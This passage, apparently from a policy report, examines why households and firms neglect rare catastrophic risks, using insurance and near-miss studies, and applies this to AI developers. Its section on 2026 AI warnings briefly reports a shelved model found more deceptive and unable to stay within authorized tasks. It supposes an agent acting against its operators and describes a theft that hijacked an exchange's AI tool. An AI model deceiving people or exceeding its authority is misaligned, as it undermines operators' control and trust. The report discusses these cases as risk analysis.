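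The main objection is that resilience might fail against much more capable AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin a cycle of improving itself and overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are testing for it. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that some resilience policies, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Others, including early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent.

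### How much would be worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the right amount of protection. He considers the risk that AI kills everyone, which is far worse than the $100 billion disaster in the worked example.

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per person. The calculation then has to allow for how much risk the money would actually remove. Jones assumes that spending an amount *x* reduces the risk to

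δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the main scenario there is a single 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Money could remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would achieve half of that reduction. Future generations count for nothing.

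| Scenario | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP achieves only a fifth of the possible reduction | 7.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |
| Risk of 0.1% instead of 1% | 0% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was too small or the spending too ineffective.

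This model also has a break-even probability. Under the main scenario's other assumptions, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%, or roughly 1 in 4,200 a year. Jones chose 1% as a cautious figure compared with experts' estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of that kind. There is even less evidence for the assumptions about what spending can achieve. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari praises Jones's paper as "admirably bold" but points to huge uncertainty about its inputs.

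Jones does establish that the case for large spending doesn't require believing that disaster is likely or caring about people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

Jones adds up the benefits to everyone, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI companies are making a mistake. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones compares AI developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, which exceeds OpenAI's value in March 2025. Governments would have to provide most of that sum, and they could spend much of it on resilience.

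### What researchers want and what companies spend

Many AI researchers believe the risk is well above these break-even points. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even if a 5% risk were spread evenly over a century, it would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, enough to justify the $20 million safeguard against a much smaller disaster. But these estimates are personal judgments, and knowing how AI works doesn't necessarily make researchers good at forecasting extinction.

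In the survey described earlier, 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This suggests that people close to the work think the present effort is too small, and it does not depend on a probability estimate. But respondents did not have to say what should be cut to pay for more safety research, which makes it easier to support.

Jones told Gilson that the right amount of spending is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", but gave no figure for current spending. The comparison is plausible for a target of $310 billion a year, but it doesn't show whether a particular developer has turned down a $20 million safeguard that would save $50 million.

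A developer's total safety budget wouldn't settle that question either. A company could spend heavily on safety work that also improves its products and still neglect the rarest disasters. It would be more useful to know which safeguards developers considered and rejected, what each would have cost, and how much risk the developer expected it to remove.

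## Do organizations neglect rare risks as households do?

Most studies of who buys disaster insurance follow households. One tracked about a million Florida policies between 2002 and 2008 and found that homeowners bought more coverage after larger hurricane losses. David Eckles, one of the researchers, also applies the lesson to businesses in Terry College of Business' *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters*, but the study examined only homeowners.

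Companies could easily behave differently from households. Many employ a risk manager, pay a broker to point out gaps in their cover, and borrow from lenders who require certain policies. But a risk manager who wants an unusual policy has to persuade a finance director who may never have thought about the risk. The best evidence comes from terrorism insurance, for which the US government collects take-up figures, and from pandemic insurance, because a policy went on sale less than two years before COVID-19.

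### Terrorism cover disappears and returns

Before September 11, 2001, most US commercial property policies covered terrorism, often only because they did not mention it. John Doyle described this to Congress when he ran the insurance broker Marsh (Doyle (2020), in *Insuring against a Pandemic*). Such unstated coverage is called silent cover, and many businesses have had similar cover for AI.

The September 11 attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers paid about two thirds of that and then withdrew, and insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies, so the shortage of cover at that point was plainly a supply problem. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover froze construction and grounded aviation.

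Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most ordinary commercial policies, on much the same terms as other cover, but they can set their own price and businesses can decline it. In return, the government shares the largest losses. Under the 2025 rules, it contributes only if the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its relevant premiums from the year before, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million. The scheme does not cover losses above $100 billion a year.

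The program pays insurers, so a business that declines coverage gets nothing from it. The program therefore gives businesses no reason to stay uninsured, although they might still hope for other government help.

In 2003, the first full year of the program, 27% of policies included terrorism cover. By 2006 about 60% did. Businesses bought more cover as the attacks receded, whereas homeowners are most likely to buy flood insurance soon after a flood. Falling prices are a likely reason. The broker Aon told the U.S. Department of the Treasury that the price of property terrorism cover has fallen by about 80% since the program began, while take-up has risen by roughly 130%. Aon earns money from selling such policies and supports the program, but there is little doubt that prices fell and take-up rose.

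Recent figures for insurance take-up depend heavily on the measure used. Counting policies gives a corner shop and a skyscraper equal weight, while measuring by policy limits gives the skyscraper more.

| Share that includes terrorism cover | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By number of policies | about 80% | 76% |
| By premium | 63% | 56% |
| By property limits | 75% | 41% |
| By liability limits | 68% | 77% |

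Most businesses still have some terrorism cover, but well over half of insured property, by value, now has none. The Treasury cannot explain the fall in coverage. Owners of large properties may have decided to bear the risk themselves, or lost interest in it. Some cover may also have moved between types of insurer, in which case the true decline is smaller than it appears.

### Who pays for terrorism cover

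Terrorism cover bought as part of a broader policy costs businesses an average of $27 a year per $1 million of cover. If every claim paid out in full, this price would equal the expected loss when the annual chance of a claim is about 1 in 37,000. Three quarters of policies include this cover, which suggests that organizations don't treat every probability this small as zero.

However, many of these businesses may never have thought about terrorism. Their insurer had to offer the cover, it usually adds only 2% or 3% to the premium, and for about 31% of policies, measured by premium, it costs nothing extra. Location also seems to make little difference, though one would expect a bank in Manhattan to want the cover more than the owner of a warehouse in rural Kansas. In 26 large metropolitan areas, businesses had terrorism cover for 50% of their insured property in 2025, compared with 52% in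 the rest of the country. Demand may be stronger in cities but held back by higher prices, partly because insurers are wary of covering too much property in one place. Still, the figures give little sign that buyers are matching their cover to the risk.

Some organizations clearly do insure against rare risks. Those at higher risk of terrorism often buy a separate policy that covers only terrorism. In 2025, such policies under the federal program cost an average of $554 per $1 million of cover, about 20 times the price of terrorism cover within a broader policy. Places of worship also buy more terrorism cover than other policyholders. Measured by premium, 72% of their insurance included it in 2025, against 58% for policyholders overall, even though it took a larger share of their insurance spending. A small congregation has no risk department, but it may know about attacks on other congregations,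 and that could be enough to make its leaders take an offer of cover seriously.

The economists Erwann Michel-Kerjan, Paul Raschky and Howard Kunreuther studied 1,809 large US corporations and found, in an early version of *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, that the larger ones were more likely to have at least some terrorism cover. This fits the search-cost version of threshold neglect, because a big company can spread the cost of investigating a risk over far more property. Larger companies may also buy it because they own more obvious targets or have more demanding lenders. As the previous section noted, financially stronger companies bought less terrorism cover, so some of them had probably chosen to bear the risk themselves.

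Limited liability explains little here, because a company that loses its own building bears the loss up to the value of its assets. After 2002, price and companies' ability to pay for their own losses explain much of the pattern, and inattention may explain why cover differs so little between cities and other places. Supply is still a problem for the worst attacks, because insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows. These are among the disasters that people fear AI could make easier.

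### The pandemic policy that nobody bought

Businesses that have bought terrorism cover since 2002 were insuring against a type of disaster they had already seen. Severe AI failures are more like a global pandemic was in 2018. Experts had warned of one for years, and smaller outbreaks had caused losses, but hardly any manager had lived through a global one.

In May 2018, Marsh launched PathogenRX, a policy covering businesses' losses from outbreaks. The reinsurer Munich Re backed it, and Metabiota, a company that models epidemics, supplied the data. According to Insurance Journal's *New Marsh Coverage Protects Businesses From Pandemic Losses* (2018), US businesses could choose which expenses, places and diseases to insure. The policy was parametric, meaning it would pay an agreed amount once a measure of the outbreak passed a set level. A hotel could therefore collect without proving that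 the virus had physically damaged its building, which ordinary property policies usually require before paying for lost revenue.

No company had bought PathogenRX, a parametric insurance policy for pandemic losses, when COVID-19 arrived. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) quotes Peter Lacovara of Marsh, who said the firm had discussed the policy with many clients in hospitality, gaming and sports but had found only "modest" interest. Other parametric policies that did not mention pandemics could have covered some of the same losses, but a broker at Gallagher said very few businesses had bought those either.

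A shortage of supply cannot explain the lack of customers. Private insurers could never have covered every business, because a pandemic hits all of them at once. The Geneva Association concluded that bearing such losses alone could bankrupt the insurance industry, and Lacovara said that Munich Re could sell only so much coverage before the policies took up its whole balance sheet. But these limits would have mattered only after many customers had bought policies, and none had. The first customers should have been the cheapest to insure, since a few policies add little to the risks of a huge reinsurer.

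Limited liability does not explain these refusals well either. A hotel bears the lost revenue when its rooms are empty, and a profitable chain has a lot to lose before it goes bankrupt. Governments did support many businesses in 2020, but Marsh does not mention hope of a rescue in its accounts of why clients declined cover in 2018 and 2019.

The remaining explanations are price and inattention, and the people who tried to sell pandemic insurance blame both. Doyle told Congress that companies rarely bought it because of its cost and because a pandemic seemed unlikely, and that they were reluctant to insure against something that had not happened for decades or that seemed "theoretical". Steve Christenson, an executive at a Marsh subsidiary, says similarly in Twin Cities Business' *Is Pandemic Insurance the Answer?* that nobody felt the risk was real and worth the premiums. Both were explaining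 a failed product after the event. A broker might rather blame its customers' psychology than its own prices, and Marsh was also asking Congress to back a federal pandemic insurance program.

Marsh pitched the pandemic policy to its existing clients, and they turned it down. If inattention was the cause, it was different from the inattention of homeowners who never think about floods because nobody asks them to. The clients may have thought a pandemic was far less likely than it was, or accepted the odds and decided the money was better spent elsewhere.

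Some businesses may have thought they were already covered. Marsh's clients worldwide made more than 11,000 claims for business interruption during the pandemic, although most property policies excluded such claims. Insurers had added disease exclusions to nearly all of these policies after SARS, swine flu and Ebola. Claims are easy to file, so some of these clients probably filed without expecting to be paid, but Lacovara said that risk managers had become "painfully aware" of the exclusions.

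Companies also had sensible reasons to hesitate. A parametric policy is all or nothing, so a hotel could lose most of its guests and receive no money if the outbreak fell just short of the agreed level. The policy had been on sale for only about 20 months, and a large company may need longer to approve a new kind of insurance. A company could also have prepared in other ways, such as holding more cash.

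Widely held companies had less reason than usual to go without pandemic insurance, however, because a pandemic damages most of the companies in a diversified shareholder's portfolio at once. Whoever provides the insurance also has to pay claims while their other investments are falling, so they will want a high price. A well-informed finance director could therefore have wanted the cover and still thought it too expensive.

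### What Wimbledon did differently

The All England Club, which runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament, did have pandemic cover. Its risk and finance subcommittee reportedly insisted on adding infectious disease to the club's policy after the SARS outbreak that began in 2002 (The Quint, *Wimbledon Had Insisted on Pandemic Insurance, Will Collect $141m*). Insurance Journal (2020) cites an estimate that the club paid about £1.5 million a year for 17 years, a total of £25.5 million. Analysts expected it to receive about £114 million for the canceled 2020 tournament, but its accounts later showed a payout of £174 million so far (Tennishead, *Pandemic scares helped Wimbledon to balance the books*). Revenue fell by nearly £290 million that year, but the club still made an operating profit of £40.5 million, compared with £50.1 million in 2019.

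An analyst afterwards called the cover "a very sensible investment". Before the pandemic, its value depended on a guess about how likely a cancellation was. If the policy would pay £174 million, a premium of £1.5 million equals the expected loss when the annual chance of a cancellation is about 1 in 116. The Spanish flu had struck roughly a century earlier, so someone who put the chance at 1 in 100 would have considered the policy a bargain. If the chance was 1 in 500, the premium was more than four times the expected loss.

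At Wimbledon's prices, an organization did not have to be unusually worried about pandemics to want cover, so price alone is a less convincing explanation for PathogenRX's failure, although a hotel chain may have received a much worse quote. Wimbledon also had more reason to buy. It earns most of its money in two weeks of the year, so a badly timed outbreak could wipe out a year's revenue, and it has no diversified shareholders to absorb the loss.

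Like a household, the club bought the cover after an outbreak had drawn attention to the risk, but it kept paying through 17 years without a claim, unlike many households. Having a committee responsible for the risk may have helped, because renewing a policy takes less persuasion than buying a new one. But one famous success is weak evidence about committees, because other organizations may have bought similar cover after SARS and dropped it before 2020, and newspapers would have had no reason to write about them.

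Insurers had no buyers for their product before COVID-19. A few months later they had plenty, but were excluding the disease those buyers wanted to insure against. Risk managers called Lacovara every day to ask about PathogenRX, which now excluded the coronavirus. Wimbledon could not renew its protection for 2021. ProgramBusiness' *Wimbledon 2021 will not be insured against pandemic* reports that more than ten insurers had contributed to the club's payout, and that communicable diseases had become uninsurable for the time being.

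### Cyber insurance and routine losses

The growth of cyber insurance shows little about how businesses treat the risk of a technological disaster without precedent, because cyberattacks are common. Most large companies have either suffered one or know a company that has.

The cyber insurance market is weakest for rare, enormous losses. The U.S. Department of the Treasury notes that insurers have adapted to swings in routine losses, mostly from ransomware, but may exclude catastrophic ones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a US think tank, attributes this gap to limits on private reinsurance and wants a separate federal program to fill it. The exclusions support this supply-side explanation, but it is still unclear how many businesses would pay for catastrophic cyber cover if insurers offered it, since the pandemic policy shows that an offer doesn't guarantee any sales.

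### When boards start to pay attention

Insurance figures do not show how a company reached its decision. Kunreuther and the management scholar Michael Useem interviewed executives and directors at large US companies for *Mastering Catastrophic Risk* (2018). Many said their boards became closely involved in catastrophic risk only after a shock, such as the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis, or a disaster at their own company or a similar one.

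These interviews are the closest counterpart to the earlier ones with homeowners. They suggest that having a board does not by itself stop people from waiting for a disaster before they act, but that companies can learn from disasters elsewhere, as Wimbledon learned from SARS. Executives tend to tell a neat story in which a crisis taught the company its lesson, which makes such interviews less reliable. Boards may also have become more active because of new rules and pressure from investors.

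Experiments could separate these causes, but few have tested corporate buyers. The professionals in the pricing experiments described earlier work on the selling side, so their reluctance to take on unknown risks is little evidence of how risk managers decide whether to buy protection.

### From hotels and office towers to AI

The leading AI developers discuss human extinction in public and warn investors about catastrophe, so they look less like the uninsured homeowner than like the owner of a landmark building in early 2002, who understood the risk of terrorism but could not find enough cover. Developers also have a reason not to insure that this owner lacked, because much of the harm from a severe AI failure would fall on strangers, and limited liability caps how much of it shareholders would pay for. Limited liability matters far less for terrorism and pandemic policies, which mainly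 protect a company's own buildings and revenue.

Still, the pandemic case suggests that what developers say about a risk is limited evidence of how seriously they take it. Hotel companies had also heard of pandemics, and a company can acknowledge a danger in public but treat it as theoretical when it sets next year's budget. A record of the cover a developer sought, the prices it was quoted and its reasons for refusing would be better evidence.

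Many businesses that use AI are more like householders, or like a restaurant owner in 2019 who had never read their property policy closely. Many of the firms that Jia and colleagues surveyed assumed they were already covered, and they may discover a gap only when they make a claim.

The way insurers offer AI cover could also affect whether businesses buy it. Businesses usually get terrorism cover by accepting a cheap addition to a policy they are already renewing, and about three quarters of policies include it. Pandemic cover required a separate policy and a separate decision, and no one bought it. The comparison is imperfect, since terrorism had already happened and the government had helped make the cover cheap. But the new exclusions are moving AI cover away from the terrorism arrangement and toward the pandemic one. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion could quote a price for removing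 it at the same renewal, so that every customer would at least be asked whether they want the cover.

Businesses that wait for a catastrophe before seeking insurance may be too late. Insurers withdrew coverage for terrorism after 2001 and for communicable disease in 2020, just when customers most wanted it.

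## Do near-misses make organizations more careful or less?

Companies can learn without suffering a catastrophe by studying near-misses, which are disasters that only chance prevented. On Christmas Day 2009, for example, a passenger's bomb failed to go off on a flight to Detroit, giving others on board time to overpower him. Companies have no record of losses from severe AI failures, so near-misses may be the best evidence they can get about how likely those failures are.

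A single near-miss can be very informative. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. Its average estimate is about 1 in 900. Suppose also that near-misses are ten times as common as disasters. If the developer has a near-miss this year, the higher figure becomes far more plausible, and the average rises to about 1 in 110. A year without a near-miss would lower the average only slightly, from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 1,000.

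In experiments, however, people often feel safer after a near-miss.

### Two ways to read a lucky escape

People often judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s and called availability. It is often useful, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. But events that were recent, nearby or in the news are also easier to remember, even if the risk hasn't changed. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a driver who sees an overturned car thinks for a while that accidents are more likely.

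Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argue in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that a near-miss can make people more careful or less, depending on whether they see a disaster that "almost happened" or one that "did not happen". Availability suggests they should become more careful, because a near-miss gives them a vivid example of danger, but they may also be reassured by remembering that nothing bad happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the alarming kind of near-miss "vulnerable" and the reassuring kind "resilient", and points out that the same event can often be read either way.

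### Flood insurance and space missions

In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin asked people to imagine they had just bought a home in a hurricane-prone area and could insure it against floods. About 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk took part, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). One group heard nothing about past near-misses, a second heard about a near-miss the year before, and a third heard about near-misses in each of the past three seasons.

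People who had heard about near-misses were less likely to buy insurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes some participants as experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, and they reacted the same way as the general public, so employing a risk specialist may not protect a company from this error. But the groups had only about 33 people each, and two groups of that size would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

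Buying less insurance after a near-miss can also be sensible. Suppose a homeowner thinks the chance that a nearby hurricane will flood the house is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, an average of 30%. The average should fall to about 24% if the house stays dry through one hurricane, and to about 16% if it stays dry through three, because staying dry is evidence that the house is in a safer spot.

The second experiment makes this defense harder to maintain. Participants had to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the probability of damage. Near-misses still had a strong effect. If people know the probability and believe it, a previous lucky escape shouldn't change their decision.

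*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports similar results from students and NASA employees and contractors, who rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near-miss about as well as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed. An organization that treats near-misses as successes may promote people for being lucky and fail to investigate what almost went wrong.

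In further experiments, people who learned about a near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley showed both groups data on failures and gave only one group a paragraph about the near-miss. They concluded that people felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

Threshold neglect, which means treating a probability as zero, doesn't explain this result, because these people could know the odds and still feel safe. A safety team may therefore not persuade its board to act by giving it an accurate probability.

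Researchers disagree about why people make riskier choices after near-misses. Dillon thinks near-misses change how dangerous an event seems to people, especially how bad they expect its consequences to be. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, giving too much weight to the case at hand and too little to how often such cases end badly. Optimism may also play a part. In a later hurricane experiment, people who learned about a near-miss that did no damage became more optimistic and took fewer precautions, although their general willingness to take risks stayed the same.

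The explanations suggest different remedies. If people neglect base rates, it might help for a company to put the failure rate next to every account of a near-miss. Dillon doubts that facts about probability are enough and recommends describing the harm a near-miss could have caused. The hurricane experiment supports this advice, because people who learned about a near-miss with obvious signs of harm were more likely to protect themselves than those who learned about a harmless one.

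Being part of an organization can also make it harder to learn. Flight-simulator experiments and an analysis of real pilots' reports to NASA both suggest that, after a dangerous incident, pilots who answer to supervisors in an organization are less likely to think about what they could have done better. An AI engineer who expects to be blamed for an incident might react the same way.

### Evidence of greater caution

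These experiments on hurricanes and space missions used hypothetical scenarios, and people don't always behave this way when the danger is real. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of two 1996 hurricanes. People in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached, the false alarm played only a minor role in whether people decided to leave.

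*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) found that near-misses made people slightly more careful. It combined seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates played a computer game with a small cash bonus. In each of 400 rounds, players chose a house in one of three villages. One village was always safe. In another, disasters struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90% of the houses. In the third, they struck about once in 10 rounds and hit about 9% of the houses. Each house in the two risky villages therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage per round, and players could see these odds throughout.

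The researchers measured how much more often players moved house immediately after a disaster:

| What happened | Rise in moves, village with rare, widespread disasters | Rise in moves, village with frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own house was hit | 53 percentage points | 45 percentage points |
| Neighboring houses were hit but the player's was not | 14 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
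| Only houses in another village were hit | No clear change | No clear change |

Near-misses had an effect, but the effect of direct losses was at least three times as large. The figures also include players who moved house within the same village, which did not reduce their risk. The 14-percentage-point figure, the most relevant to catastrophes, comes from only about 65 near-misses.

The game may have produced more caution than the flood experiment because players could see the damage to their neighbors' houses as blackened squares on a map. That would make the game's near-misses "vulnerable" ones. Airline data suggest that visible danger affects organizations in a similar way.

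### What airlines learn

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that airlines improved their safety after accidents, including accidents at other airlines. They also improved after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear signs of serious danger.

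Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives two conditions for an airline to learn from a near-miss. People in the industry have to recognize the category the event belongs to, and they have to know that events of that kind have caused accidents before.

An organization can miss a warning when a near-miss looks like a success. In 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway in Burbank, California, went through a metal fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway. Similar approaches had worked before, so they looked like successes, though they may have been near-misses.

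Luck can be hard to tell from skill, even with good data. One study used a month of surveillance records from four airports to count the times aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground, none of which ended in a collision.

| Airport | Near collisions | Encounters between aircraft | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (JFK) | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
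| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near collisions, while Memphis had the highest rate, though from only five events. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's count means that it is more dangerous or that people there are more skilled at handling aircraft close together. An AI company that catches its agents making dangerous errors faces the same problem, because its record could reflect either good monitoring or a dangerous system.

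This study is stronger evidence about companies than the experiments are, because airlines are real organizations making decisions that matter. But aviation has decades of accident investigations to draw on, and AI companies have nothing comparable for severe failures. Tinsley writes that near-misses come before many, if not most, disasters caused by people, and that organizations often fail to learn from them. But investigators usually look for early warnings after a disaster, so they hear much less about companies that noticed a near-miss and fixed the problem.

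### Companies close to a hurricane

Some companies respond to near-misses by protecting themselves too much. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied how 11,948 US companies reacted between 1987 and 2011 to 15 hurricanes that each caused more than $5 billion in damage. For each hurricane, they compared companies based just outside the disaster zone with companies farther away. The storm was a near-miss for the nearby companies, since only chance had spared them.

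After a hurricane struck nearby, companies in effect insured themselves by holding more cash. Their cash holdings rose by 1.1% of total assets relative to companies farther away, or about $15 million on average. The cash built up over the first year and returned to its old level over the next. Companies did this the first and second time a hurricane struck nearby, but not after that.

The danger had not changed. Hurricanes have struck the United States at a fairly steady rate since 1850, and in the period studied one hurricane did not make another in the same area more likely. Dessaint and Matray estimated that a nearby company had only a 6% chance of being hit by a major hurricane. Companies that were hit lost $14 million in market value on average, so the expected loss was about $840,000.

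A company that sets aside $15 million for an expected loss of $840,000 still owns the cash, so its cost is what it could have earned by using the money elsewhere. If that is 5% a year, the cost is $750,000 a year, nearly as much as the expected loss, and the cash would not prevent any of the damage. Investors also seem to have considered the extra cash wasteful, because they valued it less at these companies after a hurricane.

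Availability fits the results better than learning, local economic damage or higher insurance prices. If managers had learned that hurricanes were more dangerous than they had thought, they should have kept the extra cash for many years, since a year or two without a hurricane is little evidence about a rare risk. If local damage or insurance prices explained the cash, companies would have reacted to the third nearby hurricane as well as the first. Companies in hurricane-prone areas far from the storm also held more cash, as did US companies at risk from earthquakes after violent earthquakes abroad.

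It is less certain that the companies were overreacting. Availability also makes people worry too little in quiet times, so managers may have held too little cash before the storm and briefly corrected the mistake afterward. The best evidence against this explanation is that investors placed a low value on the extra cash.

Professional investors show a similar bias. In *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that fund managers close to a disaster avoided the stocks of companies in the disaster zone much more than distant managers did. Better local information did not explain the difference, which faded with time and distance.

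These studies support the view that inattention affects how well companies protect themselves. A hurricane in the next county doesn't change how much a company would owe people it injures, or how easily it could go bankrupt. If the company prepares more anyway, its managers must have started to think about the risk differently. But the hurricane study concerns companies' own losses, so it shows much less about the harm that an AI developer might cause to strangers.

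The near-misses that made companies and game players more careful all involved visible harm or obvious danger, while the ones that reassured people did not. This pattern fits Dillon's distinction, but the distinction would be easy to misuse, because anyone can call a near-miss "vulnerable" after seeing that it alarmed people. The theory is useful only if researchers classify near-misses before they know how people reacted, as they did in the experiments by controlling what participants read.

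### Warnings and incidents in AI

AI companies will struggle to meet the second condition for learning from near-misses. Airlines learn from near-misses in categories that have already caused accidents, but a severe, unprecedented AI failure belongs to no such category. An AI agent that almost shuts down a power grid resembles past cyberattacks, so engineers would probably take it seriously. But an agent that briefly acts against its operators' wishes and then stops resembles nothing that has caused a catastrophe, so engineers might dismiss it as a bug.

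The survey by Jia and colleagues fits this pattern. Companies' stated interest in insurance was more clearly linked to severe AI failures than to frequent minor ones, perhaps because companies learned from the minor failures that they could cope.

Several prominent events of 2026 served as warnings about AI, but none was clearly a near-miss in the strict sense. One was the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned earlier that could exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic saw the danger and restricted access before releasing the model widely, so a disaster was not prevented by luck. The restriction was a real change in protection, but the suggestion that actuaries should revise their assumptions about cyberattacks was only a change in opinion unless insurers then changed their prices or policies.

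In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Here, too, a safeguard worked, so OpenAI did not need luck. Giving up a release is also a stronger sign of caution than a public statement, because it costs money. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which suggests a more lasting change, though not necessarily a larger safety budget or more insurance.

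A test that catches a dangerous model can reassure people too much, just as a near-miss can. If a developer's tests catch 90% of seriously flawed models, one gets through for every nine they catch. Managers who see only the nine may conclude that the tests always work.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the same month was a warning rather than an incident. Coxon said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held that view, but a single poll can't show whether the resignation changed anyone's mind.

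Some safeguards did follow. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Keeping this promise would cost them money. But Coxon may have had little to do with the agreement. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter, to ask the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

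In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its own AI tools. This was a disaster rather than a near-miss. The loss was large enough to count as a severe AI failure, but it is debatable whether AI caused it. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

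For other companies whose AI tools can move money, the theft is a near-miss, like a hurricane in the next county. If they behave like the companies in Dessaint and Matray's study, they will take more precautions for about a year and then relax. Relaxing would be a bigger mistake than running down extra cash after a hurricane, because hurricane risk was stable, whereas hackers can copy a method that worked.

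Near-misses involving AI are hard to find in public records because a company that escapes harm by luck has no insurance claim to file and no victims to sue it. Its staff may also record the event as a success. New incident-reporting laws could make more of these cases public. Companies could learn more by asking after each incident what would have happened if the AI agent had been given wider access, or if nobody had been watching.

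It would also help to track both what companies say and what they do. Dessaint and Matray could do this because public companies regularly report both their cash and the risks they face. After a hurricane, nearby companies became more likely to mention hurricane risk in these reports, and those that mentioned it increased their cash about three times as much as nearby companies in general. Anthropic's prospectus discusses catastrophic risk at length, but it is the company's first, so there is no earlier report to compare it with. If the company starts publishing regular reports, researchers could check whether its warnings, cash and spending on safety or insurance rise after an incident, and how long any increase lasts.

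## Does protection fade after quiet years?

Companies that escaped a nearby hurricane held extra cash for about a year and then let it run down. Flood insurance coverage also rises after a flood and then falls, but over a longer period. One US government program backs nearly all home flood policies, so researchers can count how many people buy one after a flood and how many still have it years later.

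### How long a flood keeps people insured

The economist Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched that program's records to 643 floods between 1990 and 2007 that led to presidential disaster declarations. Nearly every county in the data had at least one of these floods, and the typical county had three.

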